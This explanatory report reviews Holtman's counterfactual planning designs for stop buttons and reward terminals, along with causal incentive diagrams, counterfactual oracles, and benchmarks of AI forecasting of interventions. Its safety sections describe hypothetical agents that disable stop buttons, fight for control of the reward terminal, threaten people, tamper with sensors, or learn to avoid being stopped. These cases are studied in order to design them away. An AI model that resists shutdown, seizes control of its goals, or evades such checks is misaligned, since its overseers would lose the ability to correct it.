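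In the real world, a separate part of the agent's program checks the button. Once the button is pressed, this part switches the agent from "go" to "stop", and the agent does nothing from then on. Holtman uses the same switch for two automatic interlocks. One stops the agent after a fixed number of steps, in case its overseers no longer can. The other stops it if U, the utility it expects in its planning world, rises above a limit. An agent that expects to achieve far more than before has probably become far more powerful, and people may not be able to react in time.

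The drawback of this design is that the agent is wrong about its own future, expecting 20 but getting 15 on average. It also doesn't prepare to be stopped. Suppose it could give up 1 during the first step to save its work, and the saved work is worth 6 if someone then presses the button. Saving would raise the real average from 15 to 17, but in the planning world it only lowers 20 to 19, so the agent never saves. Holtman suggests that a stopped agent could follow a prepared shutdown routine instead of doing nothing, but such a routine starts too late to do anything that required earlier preparation.

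Holtman argues that we confuse two agents if we expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to realise that the interlocks limit its reward and remove them. The reward function belongs to the agent in the planning world, where the interlocks have no effect. The real agent only carries out that agent's choices. Greater intelligence would help it find the best action in the planning world, but wouldn't by itself change which world it plans in.

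### A terminal for changing the goal

Holtman's third agent has a terminal through which people can revise its reward function. Its owners might want it to make people happy, and at first reward it for the number of people who smile. If it then began handing out drugs that make people smile, they could change the function to exclude smiles caused by drugs.

Adding a terminal to a factual planner is dangerous. Suppose the present function gives 1 point per paperclip, and the agent scores each future step with whatever function the terminal holds at that time. The agent can make 10 paperclips in each of two steps, for a total score of 20. Or it can use the first step to enter a function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points whatever happens. Even with a 1% chance of success, fighting the people who guard the terminal would have a higher expected score than making paperclips.

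The safer version scores every step in the planning world with the function that the terminal currently holds. Typing in a new function then earns nothing in the first step and at most 10 in the second, so the agent makes paperclips instead. When people revise the function, the next planning world uses the new one. The agent therefore accepts revisions without trying to cause or prevent them.

It doesn't prepare for them either. If the owners plan to switch from paperclips to staples tomorrow, the agent may use up all the wire today, even if it knows about the plan.

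### Incentives as paths in a diagram

The button and the terminal are examples of a general rule about *causal influence diagrams*. These are causal graphs in which square nodes stand for an agent's decisions and diamond nodes for what it is trying to maximise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use them in *Agent Incentives* to find which variables an agent has a reason to control.

Let X be a variable, d some alternative decision, and X_d the value that X would have had under d. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy, some such change to X alone would alter its expected utility:

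E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

The factual planner disables the button, which gives an expected value of 19. If the button still worked after that, the expected value would be 10 + 5 − 1 = 14, where the 1 is subtracted for disabling the button. The difference shows that the planner has an incentive to control the button. In the altered planning world, the best choice is to leave the button alone, which is worth 20. A broken button would also give 20, so the planner has no incentive to control it.

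Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive of this kind on X if and only if it contains a directed path

decision → … → X → … → utility

An incentive requires both halves of the path. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but may have no way to make that happen. Without a complete path there is no incentive, whatever numbers are put into the model. The diagram can show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. Drawing the diagram also requires knowing the causal structure well enough, which is easier for the parts of a system that its designers built.

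Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to a system that recommends posts and maximises clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system has an incentive to change opinions, for example by making the user angrier and more predictable. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increases the reward, but the system still has a reason to choose posts the user would like.

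Holtman turns this analysis into a design method. To make an agent indifferent to a variable, the designer draws a diagram of the planning world, finds every path from a decision through that variable to a reward, and deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path remains. Deleting all the rewards would also work, but it would make the agent useless because it would be indifferent to everything.

Earlier *indifference methods*, including one that Armstrong published in 2015, left the agent's model of the world accurate and changed its reward. In the stop-button example, a *balancing term* would give the agent a reward of 10 whenever a press made it miss the second step. Leaving the button alone would then be worth 10 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 20, compared with 19 for disabling it, as in the altered planning world. Holtman had earlier used a balancing term to build an agent with an input terminal,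 which behaves identically to the counterfactual planner. The newer method has the advantage that a designer can see the missing path in a diagram, whereas the older one needed long proofs.

### Ignoring one path and keeping the others

*Path-specific objectives* generalise the idea. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the state of the world into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part, such as people's political beliefs. A delicate variable is one for which it is hard to say what the agent should aim at, and which is easy to harm on purpose. The agent rates an action a by

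E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

where Z is the delicate part and Z_ā is how it would have developed under a default action ā. The agent therefore counts every effect of its action except those that pass through Z.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets the 10. An agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as fixed when it plans, so it sees no benefit in pushing and takes the long way. It still responds to where the person actually is, so it takes the short way if the person ends up in the river by accident.

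Choosing the default ā is again a problem of choosing a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate variables usually change, or freezing them at their present values. Holtman's terminal agent in effect freezes its reward function. Over several steps, even experiments generally can't identify the path-specific effect, because it combines what happens under one action with what would have happened under another. It can be estimated with a simulator or further assumptions. A poor estimate of Z_ā will make the agent choose worse actions, but it won't restore the incentive as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the agent does.

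Removing an incentive doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate. All three choices of default slowed the drift in those interests, with little loss of accuracy. But the interests still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variables are also *stable*, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to harm them. That is plausible for a reward function stored in a protected computer, but much less so for the interests of someone who reads the service every day.

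### An oracle that earns its score when nobody reads the answer

In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. It can still influence the world through its answers, as with self-fulfilling forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle* to remove the incentive to do so. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens. With F for the quantity in question, o for the answer, S for a proper scoring rule, and I_E equal to 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

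I_E · S(F, o)

and the best answer is E(F | erasure).

Scoring only erased forecasts removes the gain from self-fulfilling answers, because a forecast nobody reads cannot influence the outcome. Suppose the newspaper could make a bank run 98% likely by predicting one, but a run is 10% likely if no forecast appears. Scoring published forecasts by squared error favours a forecast of 98%. If the newspaper scores only erased forecasts, the expected squared error is 0.86 for a forecast of 98% and 0.09 for a forecast of 10%.

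This scoring also makes the oracle predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learned to answer 6, but after people read that answer, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A correct public forecast would have been 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Over training, the network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones.

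When people want a warning, they often want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. In the first epidemic example, where no public forecast was correct, the counterfactual oracle answers 100%, officials order distancing, and nobody falls ill. The answer was a correct forecast of the baseline, but it would badly mislead a hospital that used it to decide how many beds to staff.

The method also has practical limitations. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if the device erases one answer in a hundred, a hundred questions yield one training example. The automatic system must be able to check the outcome without human help, and the oracle must not be able to tamper with it. An answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is erased. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because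 the first oracle would then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer, and the self-fulfilling forecasts could return.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) drew Armstrong and O'Rourke's design as a pair of linked worlds in one diagram. Holtman's version does not require erasing any answers in reality. People in the planning world always see a blank screen, and the agent chooses the answer that best predicts what happens there. But if the screen is never blank in reality, the agent has no direct evidence of what people do when it is. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people got the answer to an unrelated question, since that told them as little about this question as a blank screen would.

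*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers a related approach for the *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that makes predictions without having goals. Users would ask it what will happen assuming its answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes the answer immediately. If that assumption contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and the system could give any answer, as in the two-box game where no demonstrator ever found a frog.

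Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, raises a more basic objection. A person who reads the answer knows that the assumption is false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes the wrong world. This objection applies if the reader wants to know what will happen now, but not if they want to know what would happen without the forecast.

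For the first kind of question, Heitzig would have the oracle report a range. Suppose a start-up's chance of success depends on what its founder and investors read. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct once published, and with no forecast the chance is 40%. An oracle that picked one of the three would also be choosing the company's chance of success. Heitzig's rule removes that choice. It starts from the 40%, adds the chances of success that would result from publishing that figure, then those that would result from publishing the new figures, and so on until nothing new appears. If the founder's response to a range always lies between her responses to the figures in it, and a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, the oracle reports 10% to 40%. However, this range omits the two optimistic forecasts, because repeated publication starting at 40% leads down to 10%.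 A variant that includes every correct forecast gives a wider range. In Heitzig's worked example it runs from 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help the founder much.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, don't need to assume that nobody reads the answer. Their predictor treats its published answer as an intervention and may forecast the consequences, but training never rewards it for them. If several public forecasts would be correct, a separate program chooses between them by written criteria that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues prove that

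P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones at any one level of training loss, and C limits how much training can increase that share. The argument for a tiny R is that causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and the argument for a modest C is that training doesn't select for such errors. The bound is only as convincing as these arguments, which concern a proposed design and are not measurements of a trained system.

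### Incentives that remain

Holtman acknowledges that altering the planning world removes only *direct* incentives to interfere with a button, and that an agent may have other reasons to do so. If the button's parts were worth 3 as scrap, dismantling it would be worth 20 − 1 + 3 = 22 in the altered planning world, against 20 for leaving it alone. Holtman recommends keeping the terminal far from the paperclip factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of scrap metal nearby.

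In a more worrying case, an agent that wants paperclips might threaten to kill people unless they help make them. The people in its planning world are modelled on real people, who believe the button works, so the threat is more effective if the agent first blocks access to the button. Holtman replies that overseers should watch for this move and press the button before the agent can block it. If they would always press it in time, the agent has no reason to try. The limit on expected utility might also stop an agent that had found a very promising plan of this kind. But these protections depend on alert people and a well-chosen limit, so they are weaker than a missing arrow in the causal diagram.

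Altering the planning world can also create new problems. People in the terminal agent's planning world find that their terminal doesn't change what the agent does. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, they ended up attacking the agent. An agent that predicts such an attack may prepare for it in the real world, where the terminal works and nobody has a reason to attack.

An agent could also build a second agent to help with its work. It would have no reason to give this helper a stop button, since the button would add nothing to the reward in the planning world. Holtman says the general problem of stopping such helpers in an emergency remains unsolved.

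Finally, if a sensor counts the paperclips, the agent may prefer to tamper with the sensor. Holtman would cap the reward for each step, so that tampering can gain at most a total of B, and install alarms that trigger a penalty of 200B. Even with a 99% chance of evading the alarms, the agent would face an expected penalty of 0.01 × 200B = 2B, which is more than it could gain by tampering. All of these measures require the agent's model to represent the alarms and penalties correctly, and Holtman presents them as ways to lower the risk, not eliminate it.

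### Can a learned model put the button back?

The stop-button design assumes that the button's effect is in the agent's program, where the designer can leave it out of the planning world. But the agent learns L from its own history. Suppose people sometimes pressed the button in the past, and the agent then did nothing and made no paperclips. Two models fit this record equally well. In one, paperclips stop because the agent does nothing. In the other, pressing the button stops them whatever the agent does. If the agent learns the second model, its planning world contains the button's effect again, and the agent will compare 15 with 19.

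This is the problem of estimating the effect of an action that the log doesn't contain. After a press, the log contains only inaction. Holtman discusses a similar failure, in which the model includes a copy of the agent's own computer, perhaps pieced together from design documents on the internet, and predicts the agent's movements from that copy instead of from the action under consideration. Holtman's definition of adequate learning rules out such models because it requires L to be right for every combination of state and action, including those that never occurred. Holtman expects random exploration and a preference for simpler models to be enough in most cases. With a stop button, however, exploring after a press would mean that the agent sometimes keeps working after being told to stop. Developers could have the agent explore in a simulator instead, or train L only on data from before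 any press.

The recommender has the same weakness. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model of the user's original opinions must not include the effects of earlier posts. If developers train it on clicks from users the system has already influenced, the data will reintroduce the path they removed from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

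It is unclear whether large trained networks have parts that a designer can edit. Holtman distinguishes a *white-box* model, which might contain a readable list of physical objects, from one that is almost a black box. With a white-box model, a designer could add an imaginary wall around the agent's computer, or give the people in the planning world powerful weapons so that the agent won't start a fight. A network's internal variables may not correspond to anything a person would name, as happened in Madapathi's experiments when the causal model had to learn its own variables.

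Most of Holtman's agents need much less than this. The designer has to control the plan's length, the reward function, the terminal's signal and the rule that stops the agent, all of which can be outside the network. The button and the terminal are therefore better candidates for large networks than a planning world in which, say, users' opinions never change.

Many agents have no separate model to alter, because training adjusts their choices directly. In theory, developers could reward such an agent for choosing exactly what a counterfactual planner would choose, but Holtman warns that the training time might be completely impractical. Holtman instead recommends adapting the training method for each design, and considers this very straightforward for the safety interlocks. Developers would at least have to ensure that pressing the stop button never lowers the agent's training reward, or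 training would teach the agent to avoid being stopped.

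## Tests of whether AI forecasters can predict the effects of interventions

As of late 2026, AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. On its index, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering "50%" every time scores 50. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people, and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes a system from Cassi AI that had passed superforecasters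 on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

Skill at these forecasts of what will happen may not carry over to questions about what an action would change. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, as if they didn't fully understand the conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expect this to improve gradually. In November 2026 they still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess how it compared with the average smart person.

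Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a planner. In Alexander's example, someone in 2025 asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer may be yes simply because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then persist. Suppose the 2026 economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 20% if it is good. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 70% after a bad 2026 and 20% after a good one. The correct forecast of a bad 2027 economy is then 60% if the Democrats win and 30% if they lose, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

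Decision markets have the same confounder, but a user can at least ask an AI system for the effect instead of the conditional probability. The experts weren't enthusiastic about this, and pointed out that one can build a causal forecast by combining many conditional ones.

### Building a causal forecast from conditional ones

This method requires a separate forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances, such as whether the economy was already bad and whether the country is at war. If the forecast economy is still worse when only the election winner changes, Alexander calls the difference a causal forecast. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which would be far too many for a human to forecast but would cost only a modest amount with AI.

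In the example above, adding one variable, the state of the economy in 2026, is enough to remove the apparent 30-point effect. The forecast for 2027 is 70% under either party if the 2026 economy is bad, and 20% under either party if it is good. Each state of the economy has a 50% chance, so the average is 45% for both parties. This is the adjustment formula from the hospital example, with a forecaster's judgements in place of death rates, and it works only under the same conditions.

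The first condition is that the variables include the confounders. If the forecaster had added the war but left out the 2026 economy, the false effect would have remained in every branch, assuming the war is unrelated to both the action and the outcome.

The variables must also exclude consequences of the action. Suppose the election does matter, because a Democratic victory raises the chance of a stimulus bill from 10% to 60%, and the chance of a bad economy is 30% with the bill and 50% without it. A victory then lowers the chance of a bad economy from 48% to 38%. But a forecaster who adds "the bill passes" to the list will find that the chance is 30% with the bill and 50% without it, whichever party wins, and will conclude that the election makes no difference.

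A forecaster can avoid the second mistake by using only facts that are settled before the election. No similar rule prevents the first, because adding more branches can't show that the list of variables is complete. Someone has to know what influences both elections and economies, and the conditional forecasts don't provide that knowledge. An AI system might have it, but its skill at choosing variables would need testing as much as its forecasts for each branch. According to Alexander, at least one company already tries something like this, and no study shows how well it works.

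### Replaying the same world

It is hard to test whether AI forecasters can predict the effects of interventions. Only one party can win a given election, for example, so nobody can score a forecast of how events would differ if another party won. Researchers could score an AI system's prediction of a randomised trial's result, but most questions of policy and history are never tested in a trial.

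US intelligence agencies have the same problem when they try to learn from their failures. A review may conclude that analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had double-checked their assumptions, which is a counterfactual claim. In 2017 IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, proposed a programme called *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* to measure and improve the accuracy of such claims, which had been little studied. Since history can't be re-run, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who coined the word "superforecaster", used the strategy game Civilization 5 to study how well people predict counterfactual worlds, according to 80,000 Hours. According to Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions*, the settings in which superforecasters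 took part included a simulated pandemic. IARPA credits the programme with helping analysts judge how history would have gone if someone had acted differently, but its summary gives no accuracy figures.

Simulators make it possible to score these forecasts because a saved game contains the whole state of its world, so one can copy the file, change one thing and run both versions. In June 2026, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) did this with Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization in which computer players run rival civilizations. One test turned a civilization into a republic, and another added 500 gold to its treasury. Lee and colleagues report a positive average "intervention gain" for all nine models compared, ranging from 0.013 to 0.062. They also gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with conditional wording but no real change. Its error was 0.165 with the wording and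 0.169 without it, which suggests that the wording alone doesn't explain how models respond. But each world ran only once, so luck could account for part of any difference between the two versions, and Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations.

The full benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It replays each saved world 1,000 times with different random events. An event that happens in 300 of the replays has a probability of 30%, so a forecast F gets a penalty of (F − 0.3)². This penalty is the first term of the squared-error formula for advisers. The second term, the unpredictability of the outcome, drops out because the replays give the true probability.

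Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, from GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout to Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran the tests in September 2026, so the results don't cover the models that came out that autumn. They used each model's lowest reasoning setting where they could, which may understate what the models can do. When they raised the setting by one level for seven models on 200 ordinary Freeciv questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%.

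### Learning a fact about a game

For the conditional questions, a model read a report on a Freeciv game at turn 60 and forecast a later event, such as whether two civilizations would be at war at turn 150. It was then given one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and forecast the event again. The right answer for the second forecast is P(Y | X), the share of replays with event Y among those in which fact X was true. There were 400 pairs of question and fact.

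In the 185 pairs where the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, 86% to 94% of the models' updates went in the right direction. But the models misjudged how far to move. On average, their second forecasts were very slightly worse than if they had kept the first, and only seven of the 24 models did better by updating. In 174 pairs, the fact changed the true probability by less than three points, so the best response was to barely change the forecast. Updating reduced accuracy most in the 56 pairs where the fact and the question concerned the same quantity, such as a loss of cities and the later number of cities.

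No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in the other games. The models' average penalty was 0.119, compared with 0.064 for the baseline. Most of the models' error seems to come from not knowing how Freeciv games usually turn out, rather than from poor conditional reasoning, because a forecaster who knew the true P(Y) and ignored the fact would have had a penalty of only 0.015. The models also failed to beat the baseline on ordinary Freeciv questions.

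These questions don't test causal forecasting either. A civilization that loses three cities was probably already weak or had strong neighbours, so its prospects after the loss differ from what would happen if a researcher removed three cities from the saved file.

### Adding a vaccine to an epidemic

The intervention questions use Starsim to simulate a disease spreading through a population of 5,000. Lee and colleagues set up four outbreaks that differ only in how easily the disease spreads. A model is given the disease's parameters and the infection counts up to day 20, then forecasts how many more people will catch it by day 40 or day 60, giving five percentiles. Each question has a second version, in which the prompt also includes a plan to vaccinate 25%, 50% or 90% of the population on day 21 with a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. Starsim replays each outbreak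 from the same saved day with and without the vaccine.

The score measures how far the forecast percentiles are from the results of the replays, on a scale where zero is perfect. With vaccination, the models averaged 1.08 at 25% coverage, 0.69 at 50% and 0.34 at 90%. Partial coverage was probably harder because the model had to work out how much the outbreak would slow, and not just that it would nearly stop. All 23 models in this comparison beat the baseline of 2.86. (The other model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, left three of the 24 questions unanswered.)

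| Questions | Baseline | Baseline's penalty | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeciv, ordinary | Frequency in other games | 0.074 | 0 of 24 |
| Freeciv, after a fact | Frequency in other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 0 of 24 |
| Starsim, no vaccine | Growth in the other outbreaks | 1.68 | 19 of 24 |
| Starsim, no vaccine | Standard epidemic equations | 0.414 | 7 of 24 |
| Starsim, vaccine | Growth in the other outbreaks, ignoring the vaccine | 2.86 | 23 of 23 |

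The two simulators and their scoring scales differ too much to conclude that AI is better at interventions than at conditional questions. The epidemic follows simple rules that the prompt mostly states, and similar models are common in textbooks, while a Freeciv game depends on thousands of moves by five computer players. The vaccine baseline is also easy to beat, since an AI model only needs to know that vaccines prevent infections. The standard equations, which use only information in the report, are harder to beat. Most AI models did worse than the equations even without a vaccine to consider.

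As Lee and colleagues note, the score also doesn't isolate the intervention's effect. Suppose 1,400 people would catch the disease without the vaccine and 1,000 with it. A model that forecasts 1,000 in both cases is right about the vaccinated outbreak but implies that the vaccine does nothing. A second model that forecasts 1,800 without the vaccine and 1,400 with it is wrong about both outbreaks but right that the vaccine prevents 400 infections. The second model would be more useful to a planner deciding whether to pay for the vaccine. Since the models forecast both versions of every outbreak, researchers could score the difference between the two forecasts.

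A more basic limitation is that the vaccination questions involve no confounding. The prompt imposes the vaccine from outside, and the models are given no records in which the worst-hit regions were the ones that vaccinated. They only have to work out the consequences of a known mechanism. The questions therefore don't test for the hospital administrator's mistake, which was to infer a treatment's effect from records of whom the doctors had chosen to treat. A simulator could test for that too. In Freeciv, for instance, researchers could show a model many games in which the computer players decided when to become republics. They could then ask what to expect of a civilization that becomes a republic, and what would happen if someone edited the game file to make it a republic. If the model gave the same answer to both questions when the replays gave different ones, it would be failing to distinguish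 observation from intervention.

There is little evidence on whether ordinary forecasting skill carries over to predicting the effects of interventions. Models that scored higher on a general index of AI ability did better on the vaccination questions (a rank correlation of 0.67), but they also did better on the questions without the vaccine (0.75). Among the 17 models with scores on both benchmarks, the correlation between scores on the vaccination questions and on ForecastBench was 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.88, which is compatible with either a strong link or none.

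It is also uncertain how far results from simulators apply elsewhere. Alexander thinks the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might be similar in Freeciv and in reality. Lee and colleagues found that forecasters set their 75th percentile too low in both. Outcomes should exceed that percentile 25% of the time, but they exceeded it 56% of the time in Freeciv at 150 turns ahead and 82% of the time in historical American measles data at 20 weeks ahead. These were ordinary forecasts, though, so they don't show that errors about interventions in simulators also occur in reality.

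### Questions about what would have happened

A counterfactual question adds a step, because the forecaster must first infer the hidden facts of the case from what happened. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) isolates this step with short computer programs. One program takes a number x, which is given to the model, and a hidden number r between 2 and 8. When x is above 15, the program returns x + r if r is below 5, and x × r otherwise. If a run with x = 20 returned 23, r must have been 3, so the same run with x = 30 would have returned 33. In the intervention version, the prompt includes r, so the model only has to run the program with the new x.

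In some programs, several values of r fit the output, so the correct answer is a set of numbers, much as the correct answer about the hospital's treated survivor was a range. The table shows how often four of the models gave the exact set on counterfactual questions.

| Model | Short programs | Longer programs | Several hidden numbers | Programs with "while" loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 42% | 4% |
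| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 55% | 73% | 41% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 90% | 42% | 74% |

Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on the intervention versions of the coding questions. For strong models, accuracy fell by 25–40% between the two versions. The models' written reasoning shows that they usually failed to infer the hidden number. Some tried every possible value, some split the problem into unnecessary cases, and some assumed a value because the problem looked too complex.

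Training can improve this skill. Vashishtha and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, only on short branching programs. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning raised its score on such programs from 14% to 59%, but lowered its score on programs with loops from 3% to 2%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, raised the two scores to 68% and 8%. It also helped with counterfactual word problems, while imitation did not. All these models are more than a year old, so the results are better evidence of which step is difficult than of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

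Many earlier tests leave this step out. If a question states every relevant fact and then asks what would have happened, the model can answer by starting again with the new value, so the question tests intervention despite its counterfactual wording. In a September 2026 survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu warn that models' high scores on CRASS, a popular counterfactual test, don't show a robust ability, because each item typically changes a single premise in a simple situation. They also find that benchmarks on interventions and counterfactuals remain scarce, and that existing ones draw mostly on common sense, Wikipedia and news rather than sources such as medical or legal records.

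Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used less artificial questions in *The Illusion of What If*. They asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 scored between 52 and 56. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded each answer by breaking it into claims and causal links, checking whether the text supported each link, and judging the whole answer against a list of points that a good explanation should cover. Among answers scoring below 60, the most common fault for every model was a missing or unsupported causal step.

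The grades agreed fairly well with human judgements, but they measure whether an explanation is coherent and complete. Nobody knows what a world without smartphones would have been like, so a convincing but false account can get a high score. The benchmark also doesn't score intervention and counterfactual questions separately, so it can't show whether the newer models still do worse on counterfactual questions.
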